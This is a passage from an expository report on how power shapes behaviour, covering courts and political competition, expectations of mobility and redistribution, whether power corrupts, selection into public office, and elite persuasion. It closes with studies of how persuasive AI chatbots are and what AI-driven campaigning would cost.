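Popova confines the theory to countries between settled democracy and settled dictatorship, and to ordinary cases in the lower courts. A weak government might publicly strengthen the constitutional court and still call district judges about cases it needs to win. So Mexico's reform doesn't contradict the theory, even though the PRI's hold on power was weakening at the time.

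Aydın tested whether political competition has opposite effects in different kinds of democracy. The sample was 97 countries, with figures averaged over 2000 to 2008. Experts rated the independence of judges from 0 to 10, and Aydın measured competition by how close the two largest parties or blocs were in seats. With other differences between countries held constant, the estimated effect of going from the least to the most competitive politics was

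```
-5.15 + 8.84 × D
```

where D is a score for civil liberties, used as a measure of democratic quality, that runs from 0 to 1. At a score of 0.2, more competition lowers predicted independence from about 6 points to 2. At 0.9, it raises it from about 4 to 7. The sign changes at about 0.58.

Most countries fell within a much narrower range of competition, so the real differences are smaller than these. Competition's harmful effect on courts is statistically significant only in countries that score below 0.3, while the average score was 0.72. Cameroon scored lowest, at 0. Epperly and Zeng object that the sample mixes autocracies with democracies. Aydın's analysis averages over nine years, which hides the order of events, so it can't show that closer contests came first and damaged the courts.

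Individual cases make the mechanism more believable. In Ecuador in 2004, President Gutiérrez survived an attempt to impeach him for corruption, then he and his allies in Congress dismissed 27 of the Supreme Court's 31 judges. When the new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, riots followed and Congress removed Gutiérrez. Argentina's President Menem, by contrast, was asked why he wasn't strengthening the courts and replied, Aydın reports, that every other president of the past half-century had had his own court and he saw no reason to be the exception. A ruler with that attitude may want an obedient court whether or not he expects to win the next election.

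The evidence so far suggests that insecurity can make a ruler more willing to accept limits, but not reliably. This effect is strongest where the ruler expects defeat to be tolerable, and where using the courts to prevent it would be difficult or damaging to the ruler.

### Voters who expect to rise

The hope of being rich later may also explain why some people with below-average incomes oppose redistribution that would benefit them today. The obvious objection is that not everyone can end up above the average, so these hopes would have to be partly delusional.

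Bénabou and Ok (2001), in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, showed that no delusion is necessary. Imagine three families, with incomes in thousands:

| Family | Income today | Expected income in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 20 |
| Middle | 28 | 32 |
| Richest | 52 | 38 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

A tax that pools all income and shares it equally would give every family 30. The middle family would gain 2 from it today but expects to lose 2 in ten years. If the tax will take effect in ten years, the middle family votes against it, even though it now earns less than the average and has forecast its income correctly.

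This happens because expected future income rises with present income, but by less and less. The middle family earns 18 more than the poorest today and expects to earn 12 more later. The richest earns 24 more than the middle family but expects to earn only 6 more. Mathematicians call such a relation concave. If f(y) is the future income that someone with income y expects, concavity means that

```
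f(average of y)  >  average of f(y)
```

So a person with exactly the average income today expects to be above the average later, and so does someone just below it.

The model also requires the tax to last into the future, and the longer it lasts, the more future income counts in the decision. People can't be too afraid of risk either, because redistribution protects them if their hopes fail. The poorest family still votes for the tax, so the model explains opposition among people not far below the average income, but not among the very poor.

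Alesina and La Ferrara (2005) looked for this pattern in the United States, in *Preferences for Redistribution in the Land of Opportunities*. They took Americans' views on redistribution from a large opinion survey, and used data that followed the same families over many years to estimate how much different kinds of people stood to gain or lose from redistribution later. People with better prospects supported redistribution less. Greater mobility also reduced support more strongly among people who thought that Americans had equal opportunities.

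That is reasonable support for the claim that expected winners resist sharing, partly because the researchers calculated people's prospects instead of relying only on their hopes. But people with good prospects differ from others in ways that a survey may miss. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up, so their answers may reflect how they like to think about fairness more than what they would sacrifice.

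### Learning which side one is on

If expecting to win changes what people will accept, then learning their position should make agreement harder. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested something close to this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They paired people as the two sides in a lawsuit by an injured motorcyclist claiming $100,000 from a driver. Everyone read the same case materials, guessed what a judge would award, and then bargained over a settlement for real money. Delay cost both sides money, and if they couldn't settle, the judge's award set the payment.

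Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the materials, and others only after they had read them and made their guesses. When participants knew their side from the start, plaintiffs expected an award about $18,600 higher than defendants did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

By the time they bargained, everyone in both groups knew which side they were on and had the same reason to want a good deal, so the difference must come from how they read the evidence. People who read it as plaintiffs apparently find the plaintiff's case convincing, even when offered a bonus for predicting the judge correctly. Buchanan and Tullock's argument for settling rules early was based on people's interests. This experiment gives another reason to settle them early, which is that people who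 already know their position misjudge what a neutral person would decide, so a fair offer looks bad to them.

The participants argued over one payment in an invented dispute, and none expected to dominate the other side permanently, so the result is better evidence about why agreements fail than about how much a powerful actor would give up.

### From rulers and voters to firms

A firm in a technological race may support limits on the winner if it thinks it could lose. How much it would give up to get those limits depends on what it would lose if it were beaten. A fallen ruler can lose his freedom or his life, whereas shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and the founders of a beaten company can usually start another. A firm in ordinary commercial competition therefore has less reason than a ruler to seek protection. It has much more reason to do so if the winner would gain power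 over its rivals as well as take their customers.

A company also has to believe that the protection would work. Epperly and Zeng left coups out of their measure because law is a weak defence against people who ignore it. Firms have an advantage over Mexico's PRI because they can rely on courts and regulators that already exist. But a company that expects the winner to become too strong for any court has as little reason to want this protection as a ruler who expects a coup.

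Stephenson's parties restrain each other because there will be another election. Companies that release a new product every year are in a similar position, because today's follower may lead next year. A race that everyone expects to produce one permanent winner is closer to Popova's new democracies, where each election may be the last. A party about to lose there has little reason to protect the rules, and a company about to lose such a race might cut corners for the same reason. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often.

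Bénabou and Ok's result depends on incomes drawing closer together, so it doesn't carry over to a race that spreads them further apart. Suppose three firms now earn profits of 10, 34 and 46, and expect to earn 5, 20 and 65 once the market settles. The average is 30 both times. The middle firm is above the average today but expects to fall below it, so it should welcome a rule that shares the later profits, and only the leader should object. If the other two also object, they may be overestimating their chances, or they may dislike the rule for other reasons, such as a fear that sharing would leave firms little incentive to invest.

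Self-interest probably influences a firm's decision more than a voter's. One vote almost never changes the result, so a voter can follow a principle at little personal risk, but a large firm that accepts a limit may change what the whole industry does and what its own owners earn. Firms also pay people to forecast, which should make their expectations more accurate, unless the forecasters also favor their own side, as people in the lawsuit experiment did within minutes of learning their roles.

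## What holding power does to people

So far this report has treated the powerful as people who calculate what they would lose by accepting a limit. Lord Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt is about how power changes the people who hold it. If it is true, a leader who sincerely accepts a limit today may refuse the same limit once he has won, even if the danger and what he stands to gain haven't changed.

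Acton wrote the line in April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman whose history of the papacy he had reviewed. In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* they argue about how historians should judge popes and kings. Creighton had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant. Acton replied that the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had set up the Inquisition, with its own courts and laws, and had punished resistance with death. He also objected that Creighton gave rulers the benefit of the doubt. He thought any presumption should be against holders of power, and should grow with their power.

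Acton's maxim began as advice on how to read history, and in it he mixed claims about who becomes great, how authority changes them, and what penalties they face. He wrote that great men are "almost always bad men", even when they have only influence, and he thought that authority then corrupts them further. He wanted historians to judge such men severely because the law had not held them responsible.

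Suppose the treasurer of a village football club steals from it. The job may attract dishonest people, in which case the club could solve the problem by choosing its treasurer by lot. Or he may have stolen because nobody checks the books, in which case a treasurer chosen by lot would be tempted too, and the club needs an accountant. Or handling the money may have changed him, in which case even an honest treasurer will get worse the longer he stays.

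### Does power change people?

David Kipnis ran the best-known early experiment, in 1972. As MacLellan (2013) describes it, 28 MBA students supervised a simulated task, and Kipnis told half of them that they had institutional powers to motivate their subordinates. Almost all of those students used the powers, and having them greatly affected how they rated their own and their subordinates' performance. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could suggest an effect but not measure its size well, and a search four decades later found no modern replication.

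The psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed a broader theory in 2003. In their account, people with power have more resources and meet less interference, so they attend to rewards, feel better and act on their impulses, while people without power attend to threats and hold back. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, in *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey supported the theory, drawing on more than 400 studies and about 270,000 people. It found that power affects behaviour mainly through emotion and amplifies traits leaders already have. But the theory predicts boldness, which is different from corruption, since a person bold enough to take the last slice of cake without asking may also be the first to jump into a river to save a stranger.

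In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) tested whether power's effect on people depends on their moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to their sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity behaved more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one behaved less selfishly. If this is right, Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt is false for some people.

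A feeling of power is not the same as control over someone else's money, however. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real control. In their first study, with 478 students at a Swiss business school, they appointed 162 leaders at random, each with one or three followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower 190, and points turned into cash. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to take 150 more at a cost of 180. Leaders with three followers faced the same trade-offs, with the loss spread over the group. The estimated chance that a leader would choose one of the selfish options was:

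| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second study, with 240 students and 168 leaders, tested whether leaders would break a standard they had set themselves. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The leaders then made 15 decisions, and 72 leaders gained power during that time. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those whose power never grew avoided it throughout the later rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. People who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it did everyone else. Gaining power had a stronger effect on people with more testosterone.

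That is the best experimental evidence for Acton. But did these leaders change, or were they offered more? Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction as

```
L + l × x  -  d(p) × max(x - n, 0)
```

Here L is the leader's starting sum, x is how far the leader goes in taking from followers, l is the gain from each step, and n is the most that social norms allow. On this account, each step beyond n troubles the leader's conscience, and this discomfort, d, falls as the leader's power, p, grows.

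The results can also arise if leaders' consciences stay the same. Suppose a leader who breaks the norm feels shame as bad as losing 100 points, however much he gains. He will turn down a gain of 50 and take a gain of 150. Extra followers also make the selfish choice easier to excuse, because three people who share a loss of 60 lose only 20 each. The timing in the second study fits this reading. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when the leader gained two followers, and then to 39% when the larger temptation appeared.

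In *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues separated the two kinds of power in a similar experiment. Having more followers made leaders reason less from moral principle, while having more payout options enabled them to act selfishly. So power probably does change how people think to some extent, but much of the misconduct in these games may occur because the rules let leaders take more.

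### How the laboratory findings have held up

In many experiments on power, researchers ask people to remember a time when they had power, rather than giving them any, and then observe what they do. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, criticise this method because participants may guess what the researcher hopes to see and act accordingly. Remembering power can also affect people differently from having it. Mead et al. (2018) point out that recalling a time of power raised people's self-esteem, but actual control over a group task did not.

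Related methods have replicated badly. In a review of 70 attempts to repeat social priming experiments, in which a small cue is supposed to shift behaviour, 12 of the 18 attempts with an original author on the team succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average effect was almost zero. Recalling a time of power is a less subtle cue than most of these, so the failures cast doubt on the power studies but do not refute them. But when researchers retested whether feeling powerful improves golf putting and similar skills, with 603 people, they found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.22). The research on power and hypocrisy has a worse problem, because Diederik Stapel, who fabricated data in other work, co-authored some of the studies collected in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a set of forum notes.

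*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effects from 48 papers and 14,871 people. On average, a temporary sense of power had no significant effect on helping, sharing and similar behaviour. In one model, the average effect was −0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.10. Power might make people slightly less generous, but the data are also compatible with no effect or with power making them slightly more generous. The effect depended on how visible the behaviour was to others.

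The findings differ for harmful conduct. Another meta-analysis, of 132 samples, linked power to more unethical behaviour but linked status, meaning the respect a person gets from others, to less. Paul Piff and colleagues famously reported in 2012 that people of higher social class behave more unethically. Bendahan and colleagues cite this as evidence about people who have or receive higher status, which conflicts with the pooled result for status. Class, status and power are different, though. A retired judge may have high class and status but no power over anyone, so Piff's finding would be weak evidence about power-holders even if it held up perfectly.

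Having little power can also lead people to lie. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power lie more to promote themselves. For example, a junior employee might exaggerate his record to get a job, while the owner who hires him has no need to.

### Who wants the job

People who already hold power are poor evidence of what kind of person gains it. *Why power brings out your true self*, in Nautilus, describes a German study that compared 76 inmates convicted of high-level white-collar crimes with 150 managers outside prison and found the inmates more narcissistic. Narcissists may be more likely to commit such crimes, but years of getting their own way may also have made the inmates narcissistic. Separating these explanations requires measuring people before they get the job.

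In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% reported totals that fewer than one honest person in a hundred would reach. The students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. To check that the task reflected behaviour outside the experiment, they also gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance other researchers had recorded through random checks over two years. Nurses who reported above-median totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent.

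*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. Students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen won money for correctly guessing dice rolls, and reported their guesses after seeing the results. Between 17% and 23% of them cheated nearly every time, so Denmark has plenty of dishonest people. But students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

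A formula that Hanna and Wang use for the choice of career helps explain both results. A person prefers the government job if

```
k + g(P, C)  >  f(A)
```

where k is the government wage, g is the extra value of the job to someone with public spirit P and a propensity to cheat C, and f(A) is what the person's ability would earn in private business. If officials can easily take bribes, g is large for a cheat and the job attracts him. If they can't, a person who cares mainly about money goes to a bank or a law firm. The Danish students fit this. Those who cared most about pay were less honest and less keen on public service, and Barfort and colleagues found that higher public wages would attract more dishonest candidates.

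The two studies show that selection matters and can work in either direction. They are weaker evidence about people at the very top. A student who wants a ministry job may have little in common with someone who wants to run the country, although about 40% of Danish members of parliament have degrees in the fields that Barfort and colleagues studied. The Danish result also can't be assumed to hold for every powerful job that pays badly, because some people want power more than money and would take the job at any salary.

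### What winning office is worth

Comparing winners and losers of close elections removes most of the effect of selection, because candidates separated by a handful of votes were probably similar beforehand and a little luck decided which of them took office. In *The Private Returns to Public Office*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014) compared winners and runners-up in Indian state elections, where all candidates must disclose their assets. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5% a year faster, and the difference held in close elections. If a runner-up's $100,000 stayed flat over a five-year term, a winner's $100,000 would grow to roughly $116,000 to $128,000.

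The gap was larger in more corrupt states and for ministers. A simple explanation is that ministers have more to sell, and that selling it is less risky in corrupt states. Office may also have made the winners greedier, but greed alone would explain the pattern only if office corrupted people more in some states than in others. The estimate misses hidden money, because candidates declare their own assets, and it leaves out people who stood only once, because measuring growth takes two declarations. A faster rise in wealth is consistent with corruption but doesn't prove it in any particular case.

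Exposure also changes who stays in politics. In *Financial disclosure and political selection*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019) used the staggered timing of state elections to study the effect of requiring Indian politicians to publish their finances. The share of incumbents who left politics rose by 13 percentage points, and those who stayed were more likely to win. Some honest politicians may have left to protect their privacy, but if dishonest ones were more likely to leave, a rule meant to catch wrongdoers also discouraged them from running again.

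### Which explanation is strongest, and what would help

Opportunity without penalty has the best support. It explains why similar candidates grew rich at different rates, and it fits much of what the leaders in Bendahan's study did. It also helps explain why people who cheat want government jobs in India but avoid them in Denmark. Selection comes next. There is good evidence that it happens, but no general rule about whom it favours. There is also evidence that power changes people, but it is weaker, because experiments that gave people actual power usually gave them bigger temptations too, and merely feeling powerful has almost no effect on everyday generosity. An hour-long experiment can't show what 20 years of deference does to a person, so a slow change of character may matter more than these results suggest.

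If power does change people, careful hiring isn't enough, because an honest appointee may not stay honest. It would help to shorten the time anyone holds power, or to divide power among more people. If the problem is selection, the remedy is to change who applies and who is chosen, but such changes can easily fail or backfire. In Denmark, higher pay might attract less honest applicants, and Hanna and Wang found that choosing the ablest applicants would leave the average propensity for corruption about the same. They also warn that applicants can game openly worded questions about honesty.

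If the problem is a lack of penalties, the remedy is to make misconduct more likely to bring one, for example through audits, disclosure or elections that people in power can lose. Unlike the other remedies, this one works to some extent whichever explanation is true. An accountant can catch the football club's treasurer whether he arrived as a thief, became one, or stole only because nobody was checking. The remedy fails when the treasurer can dismiss the accountant, which becomes more likely as he gains power.

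### When a leader trusts only himself

Penalties also work less well on people who think they are doing right, as Creighton argued in his reply to Acton. He wrote that a ruler who does wrong for an idea or an institution still does wrong, but his conscience troubles him less than if he had done it for himself. He thought that a clear ideal of society was dangerous to the people who held it, and that the Inquisition came from one. Acton disagreed about how much to excuse, but he described much the same psychology in his notes for historians. He ranked killing for religion as morally the worst kind of killing, because the crime comes from the better part of a person and the sinner is "proof against Repentance".

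Giurge and colleagues quote Andy Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who said that he had been a kind of hero at the company for helping it make its numbers each quarter, and had thought he was doing a good thing. Fastow has an obvious interest in remembering it this way, but he may well have believed it at the time. An experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, found that people adjust their moral principles to fit their actions as much as the reverse.

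A leader in a technological race can reason himself into refusing limits in the same way, and his arithmetic can be sound. Suppose he believes that the technology carries a 5% risk of disaster in his own hands and a 20% risk in his rival's, and that he has a 60% chance of winning. He puts the overall risk at 11%. A limit that gave both an equal chance of winning would raise it to 12.5%, so he opposes the limit as a danger to everyone. If his rival agrees about the odds of winning but believes that he himself is the safer winner, by the same margin, he puts the risk at 14% without the limit and 12.5% with it, so he supports the limit as a safety measure. Both may be sincere, though each has reached the conclusion that serves his own interests.

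Such a leader is sometimes right. One laboratory may be more careful than another, and a limit that hands the technology to the less careful one does harm. But his argument depends on how trustworthy he thinks he is, and he is poorly placed to judge that, given how readily people in the lawsuit experiment favoured their own side.

Others can still hold him to his own figures. If the limit also made both sides a fifth safer, the risk in his calculation would fall from 12.5% to 10%, which is below the 11% he started with, so he should accept the limit. His rival gives him no excuse to refuse a limit that doesn't change who is ahead. If he really is safer than his rival, he loses little by letting someone outside his company check the 5% figure.

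## How the powerful win agreement

A leader who has convinced himself that he is the safest winner still has to persuade other people, unless he can force them. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) count persuasion as a form of power. They write that Acton's maxim "applies just as aptly to persuasion power, including the power to persuade oneself" (quoted in a review for the Cato Institute).

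In their account, people listen to an elite because of its status, which lets it largely decide which problems and remedies they discuss. If the elite's plan then works, both the elite and its audience become more confident in its vision and less curious about anyone else's. For example, a football club's chair who once built a much-loved clubhouse might propose a grandstand at the next annual meeting. The members would argue about how many seats it should have, and nobody would ask whether the club would do better to drain the pitch.

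Acemoglu and Johnson illustrate where this can lead with Ferdinand de Lesseps, the Frenchman behind the Suez Canal. The canal opened in the 1860s and shortened the voyage from London to Bombay by four to five thousand miles, according to The Roots of Progress' *The 13th labor of Hercules*. It made Lesseps a national hero. He was a diplomat with no engineering training, but his record won backing for his proposal to build a canal across Panama. He insisted on digging at sea level, as at Suez. The National Endowment for the Humanities recounts that he discovered too late how difficult the site was, with its unstable soil. The project failed, and about 22,000 people died.

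Lesseps's powers of persuasion don't explain all of those deaths. The Progressive Policy Institute points out that the French dug in the 1880s, before anyone knew that mosquitoes spread yellow fever. The Americans who later finished the canal did know, and still lost 5,609 of their 56,000 workers. A humbler leader with a better design would probably have lost thousands too. Lesseps's status does help explain why people trusted his judgment about a place he understood poorly. He had already built a great canal in Egypt, so they weren't foolish to trust him, but that one success was little evidence about Panama. Lesseps apparently believed in the plan himself, so an honest leader could have made the same mistake.

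### Did elites persuade people or force them?

The Cato review objects that Acemoglu and Johnson define power so broadly that a government command and an argument people accept freely count as power in the same way. The objection matters here because people can answer an argument, which does them little good against a command enforced by soldiers.

Several of the book's historical cases are about force. City Journal notes that the king's courts tied medieval peasants to their lords and gave monasteries local monopolies over mills. Acemoglu and Johnson's slides describe the peasants as forced labourers. Slavery explains who gained from the cotton gin. These cases show that a new technology can enrich only its owners, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how an elite wins agreement.

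The Industrial Revolution is harder to interpret. In a 2022 lecture also called *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledged that historians debate whether British workers' incomes stagnated until the 1840s. They attribute the delay to machinery and institutions. Open Letters Review's *Power and Progress by Daron Acemoglu & Simon Johnson* instead credits the later gains to a government that stopped granting privileges to elites. The two explanations differ on what the state should do, but persuasion isn't central to either.

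Ideas may still have helped, above all the idea that everyone eventually gains from new technology. Acemoglu and Johnson call this belief the productivity bandwagon. They cite a modern version from the technology investor Reid Hoffman, who said that we could have "a bad twenty years" but that people who work towards progress will have a better future. People who expect to win have a reason to spread this belief, because those who accept it may put up with losses now in return for gains later. But the belief is sometimes true. In the decades after the Second World War, the wages of less skilled Americans grew as fast as those at the top, and sometimes faster.

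A better example of an idea with measurable effects is the doctrine, associated with the economist Milton Friedman, that a company's only responsibility is to increase its profits. Acemoglu, He and le Maire studied what happened when firms appointed managers who had been to business school, where this doctrine is common. The lecture reports that five years after the appointment, average wages in American firms were 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have been, and hourly wages in Danish firms were 2.8% lower. Sales and productivity didn't improve. The managers may have learned at business school that they didn't have to share profits with workers. But owners who already wanted to hold down pay may have looked for such managers, in which case the doctrine had less effect than it seems.

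### An elite that can pay to move opinion

If persuasion gets cheaper, how far would an elite go? Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, built a mathematical model of this. An elite gains H if it gets the policy it wants, but it needs the support of at least half the public. It can pay to change people's minds, and the cost is convex, which means that each further point of opinion costs more than the last. The elite pays only if the gain covers the cost, so the furthest it will move opinion is the distance Δ at which

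```
c(Δ) = H
```

Suppose that H is 1 and that moving a share x of the public costs kx², where a lower k means cheaper persuasion. Then

```
kΔ² = 1,   so   Δ = 1/√k
```

At k = 25, the elite can shift up to 20 points of opinion before the cost exceeds its gain of 1. If 35% of the public supports its policy, it needs another 15 points, which cost 25 × 0.15² = 0.56, so it goes ahead. If only 25% support the policy, a majority would cost 1.56, so the elite gives up. At k = 4, it can shift up to 50 points. That is enough to win a majority even if everyone opposed the policy, because the cost would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, equal to the gain.

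A larger prize has the same effect as cheaper persuasion. If k stays at 25 but the prize rises from 1 to 6.25, the elite can again afford to shift 50 points. An actor that expects to win a great deal from a transition can therefore pay for persuasion that would be a waste of money for an actor with less to gain.

### Why one elite wants a divided public

In Kunievsky's model, the elite has a reason to keep the public divided because it doesn't know which policy it will want later. Suppose 65% of people support a strict rule on a new technology. The elite also wants the strict rule this year, perhaps because it burdens rivals, but next year it is equally likely to want the strict rule or a lax one. With k at 25, leaving opinion alone this year has an expected cost of 0.28, because there is a 50% chance that the elite will have to reduce support by 15 points next year. Its lowest-cost plan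 is to reduce support to 60% now, even though the majority agrees with it. This costs 0.06 this year and an expected 0.13 next year, or 0.19 in total.

The same is true over a long series of decisions. The elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and it moves opinion towards one faster when persuasion is cheap. Kunievsky calls this polarisation, meaning only that people divide evenly over a policy, not that they hate each other.

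A rival can reverse the incentive. Suppose the elite expects to hand over power next year to another elite that always wants the opposite policy. If support for the strict rule stays at 65%, the rival will get whichever policy it wants, because it already has a majority for the strict rule and can win one for the lax rule for 0.56. The first elite does better to raise support to 70%, which costs it only 0.06 and means the rival would have to spend its whole gain to overturn the majority. The first elite then gets its way in the half of cases where it still wants the strict rule. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock".

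This protection lasts only while persuasion is expensive. At k = 4, only a unanimous public would be safe from the rival, and at lower values of k no majority would be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, very cheap persuasion pulls opinion back towards a 50–50 split even when two elites compete.

The public in this model is passive. People don't notice or resent the elite's attempts to persuade them, and they don't learn to distrust someone who has misled them. They don't persuade each other either, though real people do. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the radical John Thelwall, who called every large workshop "a sort of political society" that no act of Parliament could silence. In the model, only the elite in office can persuade, so an opposition party or a newspaper can't answer back, and opinion changes only when the elite changes it. Kunievsky also acknowledges that the model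 ignores the damage a divided society suffers, such as political violence.

### How well AI persuades someone who is listening

Kunievsky assumes that AI is making persuasion much cheaper. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far of how well AI persuades people. The researchers had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

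On average, the AI moved opinion by about 9 points. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive moved people by about 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by more than 26.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, whereas tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. However, the most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many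 claims. They probably weren't what persuaded people, because another model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

It is unclear whether this ability will stay with the powerful. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage, so a company with the best training methods could have a real advantage. But the researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. This raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching an older version of GPT-4o.

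*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including debaters. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them.

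| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but this could have been chance, and they were still about 4 points behind.

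The AI finally lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write short messages at a human pace. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its advantage may therefore be smaller in a spoken debate, where it couldn't deliver words as quickly. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

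AI also persuaded people to give money, though the sums were small. Out of a £1 bonus, people who chatted with AI gave Save the Children 21.3p more than people who chatted about something neutral. Those who chatted with canvassers from a British fundraising firm gave 6.6p more than the neutral group.

Most of this wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The follow-up wasn't part of the original plan, but it is the longest test of its kind. If the elite in Kunievsky's model paid to move opinion by 5 points and the effect faded at this rate, less than one point would remain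 ten months later. The elite would have to keep paying or persuade people shortly before a vote.

### Reaching people who aren't listening

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Real campaigns have to interest people who are cooking dinner or watching football, and their measured effects are much smaller. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political advertisements and found small effects regardless of who sent the message or who saw it.

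These results are mostly about candidates, whom voters often choose by party. Kalla and Broockman did find that campaigns persuaded some voters on ballot measures, where party labels give less guidance. An elite may therefore have a better chance of defeating a particular rule or tax, such as California's billionaire tax, than of getting its candidate elected.

The main cost of winning votes with a chatbot is getting people to talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that winning a vote through ordinary advertising costs about $100. For comparison, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta that invited people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which only about 5 cents paid for running the AI. If one conversation in twenty changes a vote, as the researchers assumed from their survey experiments, each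 vote costs $74. Recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in studies, would lower that to $48.

If the AI were free, the $74 would fall only to about $73, because nearly all the money is spent getting someone to talk. Better AI could lower the cost by persuading more of the people who do talk, but it can't make a busy person start a conversation. The cost would probably rise as a campaign grew, since the people most willing to chat would respond first. So Kunievsky is probably right that each further point of opinion costs more to shift, but AI may reduce that cost much less than the model's elite would hope.

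Suppose again that 35% of the public supports an elite's policy and it wants a majority. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who began as opponents supported the AI's position afterwards. Even if the elite could match that, nearly a third of the whole public, or about half of its opponents, would have to have a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The elite would need to reach even more people if some of the 48% would have changed their answer anyway. This would take a huge effort, and most of the effect might be gone within a year.

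Other people would be persuading too. Chong and Druckman (2007) found that equally strong arguments from opposite sides tended to cancel out, while a strong argument usually beat a weak one. If both sides in a dispute have equally good chatbots, a voter who talks to both may end up roughly where he started, while one who talks to only one may be persuaded. So when persuasive technology is widely available, the advantage goes to whoever can reach people the other side can't.

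Status, with which Acemoglu and Johnson began, helps people reach decision-makers directly. A well-known founder can get a meeting with a minister without buying advertisements, and Lesseps didn't need to win over half of France to start digging. A small audience that is already listening is much easier to persuade than a population, so the weak record of election campaigns is little reassurance about lobbying. People with money or office can also control who gets a hearing, for example by bribing television owners.

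AI companies already have an audience, because hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to the best AI, the companies that build it could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They don't claim that any company has used its chatbot to fight limits on itself. But a company that did would avoid most of the $3.68, since its users have already started the conversation.

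## When institutional checks hold and when they fail

An elite that can't win people over can still try to disable whoever might stop it. An institutional check works only if someone sees the abuse, can act on it and wants to. For example, a football club's accountant can keep the treasurer from stealing only if the accountant can read the books, can report findings to the members and isn't taking a share of the stolen money.

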